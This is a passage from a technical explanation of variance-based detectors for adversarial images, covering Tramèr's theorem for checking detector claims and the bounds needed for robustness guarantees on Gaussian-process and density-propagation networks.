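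Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one then known. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied 75% accuracy against changes of Euclidean size 1.45, while the best classifier reached 30%. The list also included the detectors of Feinman and colleagues, who used dropout variance. Their results implied an accuracy of at least 43%, compared with 36% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 had not been tested against adaptive attacks, which is the most likely explanation for the gap.

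The same check is easy to apply to a propagated variance. The share of images on which a detector is robust is at least

$$1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{miss rate}-\text{error rate on clean images}.$$

Suppose a variance detector for CIFAR-10 had a 1% false positive rate, missed 1% of attacks of size 8/255 and used a network with an 8% error rate. The detector would be robust on at least 90% of images, which implies that a classifier with 90% accuracy against attacks of size 4/255 exists. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%, so such a claim would need very strong evidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, exVDP flagged 90% of errors and 31% of correctly classified images. If those rates held for every attack of size 8/255, the same calculation would give only about 51%, which would be plausible, largely because the false positive rate is so high.

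The theorem also extends to detectors with random scores, so it gives no advantage to either sampled or analytic variance.

### What a guarantee would require

Resisting every known attack is weaker than a guarantee, which has to cover every change that an attacker could make. For a clean image x that the detector accepts, a variance detector is safe up to distance ε if

$$v(x')>\tau\quad\text{for every misclassified } x' \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x.$$

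In the two-input example, this holds for any ε below 1.487. Without the detector, the classifier is safe only up to 1.414.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, calculate limits on a Gaussian process's mean and variance over a whole neighbourhood of an input. Checking inputs one at a time isn't enough, because if each of ten inputs independently has an 85% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 20%. Their method places simple upper and lower bounds on the function that measures similarity between inputs, then carries those bounds through the prediction formulas.

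On MNIST, Cardelli and colleagues changed the pixels of one patch by up to 0.15 to find the highest variance near an image, and divided that by the variance at the image itself. The ratio rose with more training examples but fell quickly to a plateau as they added layers to the corresponding network. They suggest that variance thresholds may become less effective in more complex networks.

A guarantee of detection depends on the lowest variance among the misclassified inputs, because the attacker will choose one of those. A high maximum variance among nearby inputs is therefore no protection. But if the maximum is not much above the variance of the clean image, a threshold that accepts the clean image will accept nearly all of its altered versions.

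Refining these bounds can also require a lot of computation. It involves splitting the neighbourhood into smaller regions, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting the range of each pixel in a 28 × 28 image once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ regions. The results also apply only approximately to real networks, because the correspondence with a Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide layers.

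*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) bounds how large a change an attacker needs to turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. This bound is closer to what a detector needs, since a system could reject every answer that isn't confident, but it again applies to Gaussian processes.

A guarantee for a propagated variance would require bounds on the mean and variance through every layer of the network, and nobody seems to have published such bounds for density-propagation networks. With a sampled score, the same image can pass on one run and fail on the next, so a guarantee could hold only with some probability. An analytic score is the same on every run, so its guarantee would not have this limitation. The guarantee would hold even if the score were a poor estimate of the true variance, because the detector compares the computed score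 with the threshold.
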